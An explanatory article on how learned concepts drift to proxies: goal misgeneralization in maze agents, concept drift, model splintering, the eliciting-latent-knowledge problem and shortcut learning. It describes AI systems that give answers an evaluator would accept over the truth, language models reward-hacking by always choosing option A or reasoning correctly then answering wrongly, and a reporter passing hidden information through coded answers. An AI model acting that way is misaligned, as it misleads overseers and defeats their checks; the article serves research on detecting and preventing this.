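# How Learned Concepts Drift to Nearby Proxies Under Distribution Shift

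## What it means for a learned concept to drift to a neighbour

A machine-learning model learns concepts from examples rather than definitions. Its designers show it many cases with the right answers, or reward it for the right behaviour, and training adjusts the model until its output fits. Usually more than one concept fits the examples, and the model may learn one that its designers did not intend. Nobody notices while new cases resemble the old ones. When the cases change, the model gives wrong answers that are still consistent with the concept it learned.

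Simulated mice in a maze give a simple example. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained the mice to find a piece of cheese that nearly always lay in the top-left corner. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward for what it achieves, and becomes more likely to repeat rewarded behaviour. The mice earned a reward for reaching the cheese and nothing for reaching an empty corner. Even so, when too few training mazes had the cheese elsewhere, the standard method produced mice that still navigated the maze well but ran to the corner after the experimenters had moved the cheese.

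The experiment is based on one in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). They took a maze game in which the cheese normally lies at a random spot and kept it in the upper right corner throughout training. When they put the cheese back at random spots, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

Going to the cheese is the target concept, the concept or goal the designers intended the model to learn. Going to the corner is a proxy, a different concept or goal that agrees with the target on most training cases but not everywhere. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those the model meets later, here a change in where the cheese lies. A conflict case is a maze in which the target and the proxy call for different outputs. Reinforcement-learning papers call this a distinguishing level, where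 a level is one maze layout. Moving the cheese away from the corner doesn't always create a conflict, because a corner-seeking mouse would still collect the cheese if the only path to the corner ran over it.

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. They contrast it with a failure of capability, such as a mouse getting stuck against a wall, and consider it potentially worse because a competent agent can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes. They define it by behaviour, so the agent only has to *appear* to pursue another goal, and they grant that some further goal might explain the same runs. The claim that the mouse learned to go to the corner is therefore a hypothesis, though a well-supported one.

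### Nearness as a rate of disagreement

Cheese and corners have little to do with each other as ideas. They are neighbours only in mazes where the one lies in the other, so any measure of nearness has to mention the cases over which one compares the concepts. The simplest measure is the rate of disagreement. For two concepts f and g, and a distribution P of cases, it is the probability that the two give different answers to a case drawn from P:

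d(f, g; P) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ g(x) ], with x drawn from P.

Suppose that 2% of training cases are conflict cases, that the correct answers follow the target, and that the model applies the proxy without error. The model scores 98% in training. If 60% of later cases are conflict cases, its score falls to 40%. The drop comes entirely from the change in the mix of cases, since the model and both concepts stay the same.

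Testing on held-back training data does not reveal that the model has learned the proxy, because that data contains the same 2% share of conflict cases and the model scores 98% again. A second model that has learned the target but errs at random on 2% of cases also scores 98%. It still scores 98% after the shift, when the first model scores 58 points lower. Testing on conflict cases alone would distinguish the models before the shift, since the first scores 0% and the second 98%, but the designers need some idea of what the proxy is to know which 200 cases to pick out.

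Trained models rarely follow the target or the proxy exactly. One that followed the target in half of the cases where the two conflict would be 99% accurate in training and 70% accurate after the shift. Small departures from the proxy have little effect on the error rate. By the triangle inequality for disagreement rates, a model that differs from the proxy on 1% of cases has an error rate within one percentage point of the proxy's. Its error rate is therefore between 1% and 3% in training and, if it still differs from the proxy on 1% of cases after the shift, between 59% and 61% there.

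An average can also hide where the disagreement occurs. Work on generalization often divides data into environments, which are groups of data gathered under one set of conditions, such as one prompt style or one source. (In reinforcement learning, an environment is the game or world in which the agent acts.) A disagreement rate of 2% over ten environments of equal size might be 2% in each, or zero in nine and 20% in the tenth. In the second case, designers who happened to leave out the tenth environment would have no conflict cases.

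Abdel Sadek and colleagues define something close to this measure for agents. They write α for the share of distinguishing levels in training and β for the larger share in deployment. In this notation, the worked example has α = 0.02 and β = 0.6, though they are mainly concerned with α very near zero and β very near one. Their measure differs from a plain disagreement rate in two ways. First, it tests in one direction only. A level counts as non-distinguishing if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, whether or not the reverse holds, because pursuing the proxy as well as possible then loses no reward. Second, they set a minimum loss C, so that a level counts as distinguishing only if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best attainable reward. A plain disagreement rate gives trivial and disastrous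 errors the same weight. From these definitions they prove a theorem about when ordinary training can end in the wrong goal.

### Three things that go by the name of drift

A trained model drifts when its working concept moves away from a target that stays fixed. The word "drift" covers three different events, because a neural network's answer depends on three things that can each change. These are the case x, the context c (for a language model, the instructions and earlier text that come with the question), and the weights w (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

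**New inputs.** The inputs change while the weights and context stay the same, as in the mouse example. The mismatch already existed when training ended, and testing a few cases where the concept and its proxy disagree would have revealed it then. "Drift" is a figure of speech here, since only the model's score changes.

**Context.** The weights stay fixed, but the surrounding text changes which concept the model applies. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists in-context learning, which works through such text, alongside fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to adapt a large general-purpose model to a task. Suppose a language model sorts complaints by urgency, and someone puts three sample ratings before the next batch. If the urgent samples all happen to be long, the model might sort that batch by length and return to urgency in the next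 conversation. The full function from text to answer has not changed, because the context is part of its input, but the samples have changed the rule that maps complaints to ratings within that context. The boundary between the context and the case being rated is partly a matter of convention.

**Further training** changes a model's weights. Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on a smaller and usually more specialised dataset, and reinforcement learning can serve the same purpose. The model may then drift in the literal sense, using the target concept before the further training and a neighbour afterwards.

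Comparing answers to the same cases partly distinguishes these events. If the answers change when only the surrounding text changes, the cause is context, and if they change between the model before fine-tuning and the model after it, in the same context, the cause is training. But fine-tuning could move a model from the target to the proxy without changing any answers if the two agree on every case in the comparison. The change would then appear only months later, when new inputs arrived, and it would look like an old mismatch. To show when the change happened, the comparison must include conflict cases, where the target and the proxy give different answers.

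Researchers can look for evidence of which concept a model uses in its activations as well as its answers. Activations are the layers of intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and output, and they differ from one input to the next. Sometimes examples with a concept and examples without it separate along a direction in the space of activations, called a concept direction. Researchers can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the concept from the activations. But a probe trained only on cases where the target and proxy agree may be detecting either one.

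### The older statistical term

"Concept drift" already had a different, established meaning in statistics and data mining. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, credits the term to Schlimmer and Granger, who presented a learning algorithm that adapts to change in 1986. Žliobaitė illustrates it with a woman named Kate who reads the news. Kate is assigned an article and suddenly becomes interested in meat prices in New Zealand. Her interest in property news grows slowly as she warms to the idea of buying a flat. A program that learned her tastes from last year's reading will now recommend the wrong articles, because the program has stayed the same while her interests, which are its target, have changed.

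Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, define concept drift as a change over time in the joint distribution P(X, y) of inputs X and labels y. This distribution is the product of P(X), which describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y|X), which describes how labels depend on inputs. Researchers call a change in P(X) alone virtual drift, and a change in P(y|X) real or actual drift.

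Beyond this, the terms are used inconsistently. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) reports that some authors use "concept shift" for abrupt changes and "concept drift" for gradual ones, while others apply "concept drift" only to real drift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) also counts new classes as concept shift, as when a classifier trained only on dogs and cats is shown a fox. Concept shift in the narrow sense, a change in the true relation between inputs and labels, is the useful contrast with a drifting model.

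The mouse example involves no such change. The cheese was the right destination throughout, and only P(X), the frequency of each maze layout, changed. Tamang and colleagues call this covariate shift, and illustrate it with a classifier trained on dogs on grass that is then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. Lu and colleagues remark that a change in P(X) alone does not affect the decision boundary, the line between inputs that should get different labels. This is true of the correct boundary, but the learned boundary may have been wrong all along in a region with few training examples, and a change in P(X) is enough to put most inputs in that region.

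An operator who watches only the error rate could easily confuse a change in the world with an old mismatch that has just surfaced. The Drift Detection Method, which Lu and colleagues describe as one of the most cited tools in the field, tracks a model's errors on incoming data. It begins training a replacement when the errors rise past a warning level and switches to it if they reach a higher level. A fall in accuracy from 98% to 40% would trigger it in either case. Hinder and colleagues similarly call the connection between a model's losses and real drift "rather vague".

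A better way to distinguish the cases is to ask whether the old labels would still be right today. Kate's would not, since the articles she chose last year may bore her now. The mouse's labels would still be right because every training maze had the correct reward, but too few of those mazes were conflict cases. Retraining on recent data might fix both problems, by replacing Kate's outdated labels and by adding the conflict cases missing from the mouse's training.

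### Model splintering

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a more general form of the problem, which he called "model splintering". Features that occur together in familiar situations stop occurring together in new ones, so a goal stated in terms of those features no longer has a definite meaning. Armstrong thought that a large share of the problems in AI safety were of this kind.

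One of his examples, taken from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a factory that sorts two kinds of object. Bleggs are blue, furred and egg-shaped, glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and do not glow. As long as every object is one or the other, a sorter can go by colour, shape or texture and never make a mistake. Then a furred, red, egg-shaped object arrives that contains vanadium but does not glow. A sorter going by colour would call it a rube, while one going by shape or texture would call it a blegg.

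Armstrong's formal version treats a model of the world as a set of features, a set of situations in which the model holds, and probabilities that link the features. A refinement covers at least the same situations and does better by some standard, often by adding features. A reward for counting red objects in the old model can carry over to the new one as "count red objects" or as "count smooth objects", which give the same count on ordinary rubes and bleggs. The reward splinters if its natural extensions disagree in the new situations, or if it has no natural extension. Adding detail doesn't always cause splintering. For example, distinguishing reddish-purple rubes from red ones leaves the count unchanged.

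The word "natural" is needed to rule out extensions such as "count every red object except this one", which also agrees with all past cases. If such extensions were allowed, every reward would splinter at the first new object. Armstrong excluded them by requiring extensions to be simple to define, and acknowledged that this requirement was loose. Which extensions are simple for a given learning system is a large, separate question.

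The disagreement rate assumes that someone knows the correct answer under the target concept in every case, but when a concept splinters, there may be no such answer. To say that a model is wrong on 60% of cases, someone must know the answer in all of them. This is easy with the mouse, but the factory's owners may never have decided what they wanted done with a furred red egg. Armstrong distinguished preferences that people haven't spelled out from preferences that are undefined even for the people who hold them. More human feedback can settle the first kind, but for the second, people have to choose what they want. He proposed concept extrapolation, which aims to extend a concept safely into the new situations.

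One early reader objected that Armstrong had conflated being out of distribution with splintering. Suppose a classifier is trained only on pictures of black cats and white dogs, so that it learns to tell them apart by colour, and then receives pictures of white cats and black dogs. It is now out of distribution, meaning that its inputs no longer come from the distribution it was trained on, but its features and probabilities have not changed. The reader suggested that splintering instead occurs when a learning system revises its own features. Armstrong asked why the difference mattered if the same insights might apply to both. The reader replied that it matters for prevention, because one can guard against the first problem by watching for changes in the inputs, while preventing the second requires changing how the system learns.

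## Why correct feedback can leave the wrong concept standing

Every reward in the maze experiments was correct, and some of the mice still learned to run to the corner. Removing errors from the feedback, such as mislabelled examples or rewards for the wrong thing, is not enough to prevent a wrong concept. Two theorems explain why. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved one about training in which conflict cases are rare. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved the other in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. It concerns questions on which the people giving feedback could not recognise a conflict case.

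### Rare conflict cases

The maze theorem concerns a family of levels, each written θ. A goal is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step the agent takes. The true goal R rewards reaching the cheese, and the proxy goal R̃ rewards reaching the corner. The return V(π; θ) is the expected total reward of a policy π in level θ, with later rewards counting for less. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale the return to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that the policy observes which level it is in.

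In a non-distinguishing level, a policy that is best for the proxy loses no true return, while in a C-distinguishing level at least one such policy loses more than C, though others may not. In the corner maze, for example, the proxy rewards only the first visit to the corner, so a mouse gets a perfect proxy score whether it stops there or goes on to fetch the cheese, but it loses the whole true reward only if it stops. Levels in which pursuing the proxy can lose some true return, but never more than C, belong to neither class, and the theorem assumes there are none.

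The theorem uses a tolerance, ε, in addition to α and β, the shares of C-distinguishing levels in training and deployment. Real training stops before it finds the best possible policy, so the theorem assumes that training might produce any policy whose average return is within ε of the maximum.

Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy has all of these properties:

- In training, its average true return is within ε of the best.
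- In deployment, it is optimal for the proxy goal.
- In deployment, its average true return is more than βC below the best.

The proof constructs such a policy by choosing its behaviour separately for each level, which is possible because the policy can see the level. In every C-distinguishing level, the policy behaves in a way that is best for the proxy but loses more than C by the true goal. Such behaviour exists by the definition of a C-distinguishing level. In every other level, the policy can behave in any way that is best for the proxy.

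In non-distinguishing levels, this policy earns the same return as one that is perfect for the true goal, because whatever is best for the proxy there is also best for the true goal. Their returns can differ only in the share α of training levels that are distinguishing, and by at most 1 in each, because returns lie between 0 and 1. The average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε, so the policy passes. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, so its average loss exceeds βC.

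Take α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, and suppose for simplicity that a perfect policy earns 1 in every level. The proxy-following policy earns at least 0.99 in training, where the pass mark is 0.98. In deployment it loses more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it earns less than 0.55. A mouse that sits in an empty corner and earns nothing in distinguishing levels would still earn 0.99 in training, but only 0.1 in deployment.

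The condition α ≤ ε is stricter than necessary. A policy that loses 0.51 on average in distinguishing levels loses only 0.51α overall in training, so with a tolerance of 0.02 it would pass at any α up to about 0.039. At α = 0.04 or above, no policy that loses more than 0.5 in every distinguishing level can pass, but one that fails in only some of them still can. At α = 0.1, for example, a policy could follow the proxy in a fifth of the distinguishing levels, earn nothing there, and lose only 0.02 overall. If deployment levels came mostly from that fifth, the result would be as bad as before.

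This argument shows which policies could pass, not how likely training is to find a bad one. A policy that goes to the cheese everywhere also passes, with zero loss, and so does one that goes to the cheese in ordinary levels and stands still in the rare ones. When α is below ε, a policy can do anything in the rare levels and still pass, so following the proxy is only one option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they describe what is possible and do not model inductive bias, which is a learning method's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. Their maze experiments provide the evidence that training does sometimes find the proxy policy.

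Reducing the tolerated loss, ε, helps only if training includes some conflict cases. If α is above zero, setting ε to zero rules out the proxy-following policy, because any loss disqualifies it. If α is zero, the proxy-following policy still passes, because no amount of optimisation can separate two policies that earn the same reward in every training level.

An obvious remedy is to find the rare levels and train on them more often. The same researchers prove that an idealised method of this kind, minimax expected regret, avoids the problem. But their proof assumes that designers can train on the distinguishing levels once they have identified them, and that the reward in those levels is correct. Both conditions are easy to meet with cheese in a maze, but much harder to meet when designers want a model to tell them something they cannot check.

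### Questions the evaluator cannot check

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system operates sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. A model called the predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve of. Some of the plans it finds may be too complicated for anyone to follow, and a plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, even though the footage looks fine.

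The simplest proposal was to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People would train it on simple scenarios where they were sure what had happened, and hope it would also answer correctly in complicated ones.

Two different reporters could do well in this training. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor has inferred about the room into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer. As long as people label the simple scenarios correctly, both reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss, the error score that training reduces. If people mislabel any, the human simulator has lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues did not claim to know which reporter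 training would find, but thought the uncertainty was reason enough to worry.

The target here is what the system's own model of the world implies about the room, and the proxy is what an evaluator would judge true. The two conflict in scenarios that would fool the evaluator. Watching the footage more carefully cannot produce correct labels for these scenarios, because an evaluator who could label them correctly from the footage would not be fooled.

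Someone other than the observer can provide the labels, but this helps only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues considered having one person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who watches, and then write the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could discover. The operator knows which one they exploited, while the observer may think of three others, check those and find nothing. A reporter that simulates the observer would get such cases wrong. A reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, would get them right but would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody understands. Giving people AI assistants has the same limitation. It lets them label more cases, but a reporter that simulates the assisted people fits all of the new labels too.

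### The impossibility theorem

Christiano and colleagues argued informally, by constructing cases. Friedl and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of the causes involved in a decision. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions, and diamonds for utility, the score that training tries to raise. An arrow between two facts shows a causal influence, and an arrow into a decision shows information available to whoever decides.

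The running example is an AI weather reporter that answers questions using three measurements (temperature, rainfall and wind speed). In the diagram, arrows run from the measurements and the question to the answer. Arrows also run from sunshine to the measurements, because sunshine affects them. The developers and the model see the same weather reports, which don't record whether the sun was shining. The developers can check an answer about temperature against the measurement, but they can't check an answer about sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the utility. Sunshine is *latent* for the developers, meaning that they do not observe it directly. The model does not observe it either, but it may be able to infer it from the measurements, perhaps better than the developers can.

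In this framework, a distribution shift is a change in how some of the variables behave. Reports might start to arrive from a hotter country, where the average temperature is 20°C instead of 10°C, or the wind gauge might jam and always show no wind. An agent is a rule that assigns a policy to every possible shift. It is *robustly capable* if that policy is always the best one for the utility, which is a demanding standard. If developers score answers about wind against a second weather station, a robustly capable agent will stop answering "no wind" once the gauge jams and will estimate the wind from the other measurements.

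Each agent also has its own causal model of the world, which may be wrong. Friedl and colleagues call an answer *honest* if it is the most probable value according to that model, given what the agent observes, and *truthful* if it is correct. A football referee whose linesmen are 99% accurate will sometimes make an honest call that is false. So will a referee who wrongly thinks his perfectly reliable linesmen have taken bribes. But if an agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The proof covers almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility in which the best policy depends on conditions in the world and the agent's answer affects only its score.

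Developers who try to train honesty by rewarding true answers actually reward answers that an evaluator judges to be true. Friedl and colleagues represent this by adding the evaluator's best guess to the diagram and scoring the agent 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. They call an agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess an *evaluation simulator*, or a human simulator when the evaluator is a person.

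The result is worst when the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. If an engineer labels programs as correct or incorrect and mislabels 5% of them at random, the best guess at the engineer's label is still the correct label. But if the engineer always approves programs with one subtle kind of bug, the best guess for those programs is "correct", and an agent has to give that wrong answer to maximise its score. When mistakes can be learned in this way, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

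The impossibility theorem covers the better case, in which feedback during training is perfect. It has four conditions:

- The training score depends on whether the answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes under any of the training distributions.
- The evaluator does make mistakes under some distribution outside training.
- The training strategy is *indifferent* between all agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions. For all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

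Under these conditions, the strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The argument compares two scoring rules. One rewards the answer most likely to be true given the agent's information, and the other rewards matching the evaluator. Throughout training the evaluator is right, so both rules reward the same answers and have the same optimal policies. There is an agent that is optimal for the matching rule under every distribution, in training or outside it, because one can define it one distribution at a time. On the training distributions this agent is also optimal for the truth rule, so it is one of the robustly capable agents, and an indifferent strategy might produce it. Under a distribution where the evaluator errs, it gives the evaluator's wrong answer.

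In the weather reporter example, suppose the evaluator takes warm, dry reports to mean sunshine and cold ones to mean cloud. The training reports all come from summer, and this rule is right for every one of them. Then a cold, dry report arrives in January. A model that has learned more about weather than the evaluator may infer a clear sky. If so, an honest agent would answer that the sun was shining, while an evaluation simulator would answer that it was not, even though the two have identical training records.

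This failure resembles the case α = 0 in the maze theorem. The proxy does not hurt performance in training, so better optimisation does not remove it. Allowing for imperfect training would only let more agents pass. Unlike the maze theorem, this result does not quantify the damage, which depends on how often the evaluator errs after the shift.

Economists can design mechanisms that reward honesty, but Friedl and colleagues argue that these act on an agent whose aims are already fixed, in a situation where the reward is real. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you, and the auctioneer has to hand over the object to the winner. A deployed model receives no reward for an honest answer, so training must have shaped its aims so that it answers honestly anyway.

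### How much rests on indifference

Friedl and colleagues write in their abstract that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. Their theorem is narrower, because it covers only indifferent strategies, and a strategy can depend only on behaviour without being indifferent. If ordinary training reliably led to direct translators, perhaps because they were simpler than human simulators, then ordinary feedback would produce honest agents, and developers who knew this would have solved the problem.

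The definition of indifference also refers to what the developers know. If, for all they know, training could produce any agent with a perfect record, it follows almost immediately that they cannot rule out a bad one. The substantive step in the proof is showing that the evaluation simulator has a perfect record. This is worth establishing, but the theorem's practical importance depends on which of the agents with perfect records training actually produces.

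*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning on four-option school mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but choosing A without reading the question earned as much as solving the problem, so α = 0 here. It then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled.

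Many of the models had learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, chose it about 99% of the time and got about 26% of the answers right, roughly what guessing would achieve. The same model got about 67% right when the options had also been shuffled in training. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 82% to 31%. Yet some larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems after training on the same rewards. Size alone did not explain the difference, since Llama 3.1-8B was the second largest of the ten models and still learned the shortcut. The design may also have favoured the shortcut, because the first stage of training asked only for a letter and left no room for working through the problem.

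So in practice the training favoured one solution over another, and which one depended on the model. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, similarly found that the goals maze agents pursue in unfamiliar situations can be predicted from their training history. Developers might therefore learn to anticipate the outcome, but being able to predict it doesn't ensure that it will be the target.

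Mishra and colleagues also found models that worked out the right answer but did not give it. A second language model, used as a judge, found that Qwen2.5-3B reasoned soundly but then chose the wrong answer on about 66% of the test problems. A check that looked only for the correct final number in the reasoning gave a figure of 19%. These estimates differ widely, but both are far higher than for the same model after shuffled training (about 6% and zero). This is a mild version of the SmartVault problem, since the system contains the correct information but its answer does not reflect it. Here, though, anyone can read that information in the model's written reasoning.

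Learnable mistakes may also do less harm in practice than in theory. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Collin Burns and colleagues, in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of its errors, though not all. A robustly capable agent would have copied every error it could predict. Perhaps the strong models already had the relevant concept, and it was easier to fit than the weaker model's misunderstanding of it.

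Harris and colleagues instead describe the evaluator in each training prompt and then, at deployment, describe a better evaluator than any in training. In one test, models judged whether a user's answer to a simple sum was correct. The training reward for wrongly agreeing with the user varied with how suggestible the described evaluator was. When the prompt then described a strict evaluator, the rate of wrongly agreeing was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions. However, only six of the nine training runs responded strongly to the description. In the other test, every training response on political topics was slanted. Asking for an unbiased response raised a score for even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, still well below the model's 82.0% before the slanted training.

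The method has some appeal in light of the theorem, because if a model learns to give whatever answer the described evaluator would judge true, then describing an infallible evaluator makes the proxy match the target. But no training example involves an infallible evaluator, so correct training answers alone do not determine how the model will respond when someone describes one.

### Telling the two reporters apart by how they work

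The direct translator and the human simulator behave identically in training, so Christiano and colleagues looked for differences in their internal computation. They proposed adding a penalty to the training loss that would be higher for the human simulator. With error-free labels, training would then favour whichever reporter had the lower penalty.

One proposed solution was to penalize complexity. The human simulator has to contain an entire model of how a person reasons, while the direct translator only needs a mapping from parts of the predictor to human concepts. The penalty favors the translator if that mapping is short. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, and the question is how many people are in the room, the mapping could be very long. It could also grow with the predictor, while the model of the person stayed the same size.

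A penalty on computation time looked more promising, because the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a well-chosen set of hard training questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for relying on the last things the predictor computes. The human simulator needs the predicted footage, which is computed last, whereas the translator can use the theft itself, which is computed earlier. The counterexample is a careful robber who first tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. The predictor can compute that people will notice nothing before it computes whether the diamond is gone, so the human simulator's dishonest answer is available before the translator's honest one.

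Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited further proposals. It received 197 and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Sam Marks won a prize for proposing to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predicted world changes only slightly. A thief might, over ten robberies, put a fake picture in front of the camera faster each time, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives much the same answers about the ninth and tenth robberies, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is missing in the first nine and safe in the tenth. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but may greatly change the world it describes, so the direct translator's answers would jump as well.

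Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI system, for instance by letting that system guess the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center replied that a dishonest reporter could use some of its answers as a code. For example, if people don't know what is happening on the dark side of the moon, the reporter can give any answer to questions about it, and use those answers to pass information to the second system.

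The researchers wanted a method that works whatever a network has learned, so they rejected a proposal as soon as they could describe a plausible counterexample, meaning a predictor for which it would fail. A penalty that fails for a predictor made of sentences might still work well for the networks that people actually train, and only experiments can settle that. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%. The impossibility theorem does not count against this work either, because a strategy that selects agents by their internal computation is not indifferent between them. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest providing feedback with interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings.

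Any such method needs something inside the model that corresponds to the question. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so a question about sunshine always refers to something in the agent's own model. They acknowledge that a very advanced system might divide up the world differently, which would make it unclear what an honest answer is. This difficulty is similar to the one raised by Armstrong's furred red egg, except that it would be the model, not the factory's owners, that lacked a settled concept.

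## Which neighbouring concept a model settles on

The two theorems establish which concepts could survive training, but not which one will. In practice, training tends strongly to favour features that are easy to extract from the input and to build on whatever the network learned first. Most of the evidence comes from small game-playing agents and image classifiers, because in these settings researchers can train on data where two concepts coincide and then test on data where they differ.

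### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization in neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. They altered games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising moves. In one of these games, CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always next to a wall at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random spots, the agent still got past the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

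They then trained more agents with the coin at a random spot in some of the levels. Moving it in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often helped further. A character running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so they also worked out how often it would miss an invisible coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed the visible coin less often than that, so the coin had some influence on them.

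The reliance on location was harder to remove in the cheese maze than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region in the upper right where the cheese could be, and the agents kept using location until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that an agent heading for the corner ends up close to any cheese nearby, so it needs only a short detour to reach it. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level may get no reward.

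In a third game, keys and chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so the supply of keys limited the reward, but in the test mazes this ratio was reversed. There, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because the agent succeeds at it more often than at opening chests.

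Each agent in these experiments had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used these estimates to adjust the actor. To find out what the CoinRun critic had learned, the researchers compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, whereas an actor following the critic's estimates would have stayed beside the wall, where they were highest. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right, so an agent trained on one reward may learn more than one proxy for it.

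Langosco and colleagues expected a model to learn a proxy instead of the target when the proxy uses simpler features or is rewarded more often, but they did not test these explanations separately. Researchers working on image classifiers had already tested the simplicity explanation.

### Shortcut learning in image classifiers

In supervised learning, where a model trains on labelled examples, this problem is usually called shortcut learning. For example, a network meant to recognise ducks may rely on the water behind them. The term is widely used, but *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

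In the best-known example, from 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People mostly identified the pictures by shape, while convolutional networks, then the standard kind of image network, mostly identified them by texture. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin might lead such a network to call it an elephant.

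Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) later challenged this conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture in those pictures covered the background as well as the object, so it filled more of the image than the shape did. It also carried colour and pieces of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A conventionally trained network, ResNet-50, kept 80% of its accuracy without texture, but only 28% when they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small-scale shape. People kept 76% on the shuffled pictures. The same architecture kept 62% with a modern training recipe, so much of the weakness came from how these networks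 were trained.

Putting two cues in conflict shows which one the model follows, while removing a cue shows how much the model relies on it. The conflict test is more relevant to drift, but its result depends on how strongly each cue appears in the test images as well as on what the model learned.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature of their artificial data as simpler if a boundary with fewer straight pieces is enough to sort the examples by it. They also stacked handwritten digits on photographs, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck, so that either half of the image was enough to get the label right. The networks relied entirely on the digits. Swapping the digits at random reduced performance to chance, while swapping the photographs made no difference.

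In some of their artificial data, the simple feature predicted the label less reliably than the complex ones, but the networks still relied on it alone. A proxy can therefore survive even when some training cases contradict it and a perfectly accurate alternative is available. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined simplicity bias more generally and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

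Hermann and colleagues separated two properties that this work had tended to mix. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They generated data from two hidden features and made one more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. Because the features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use both to some extent. They therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the more available feature minus the ideal classifier's.

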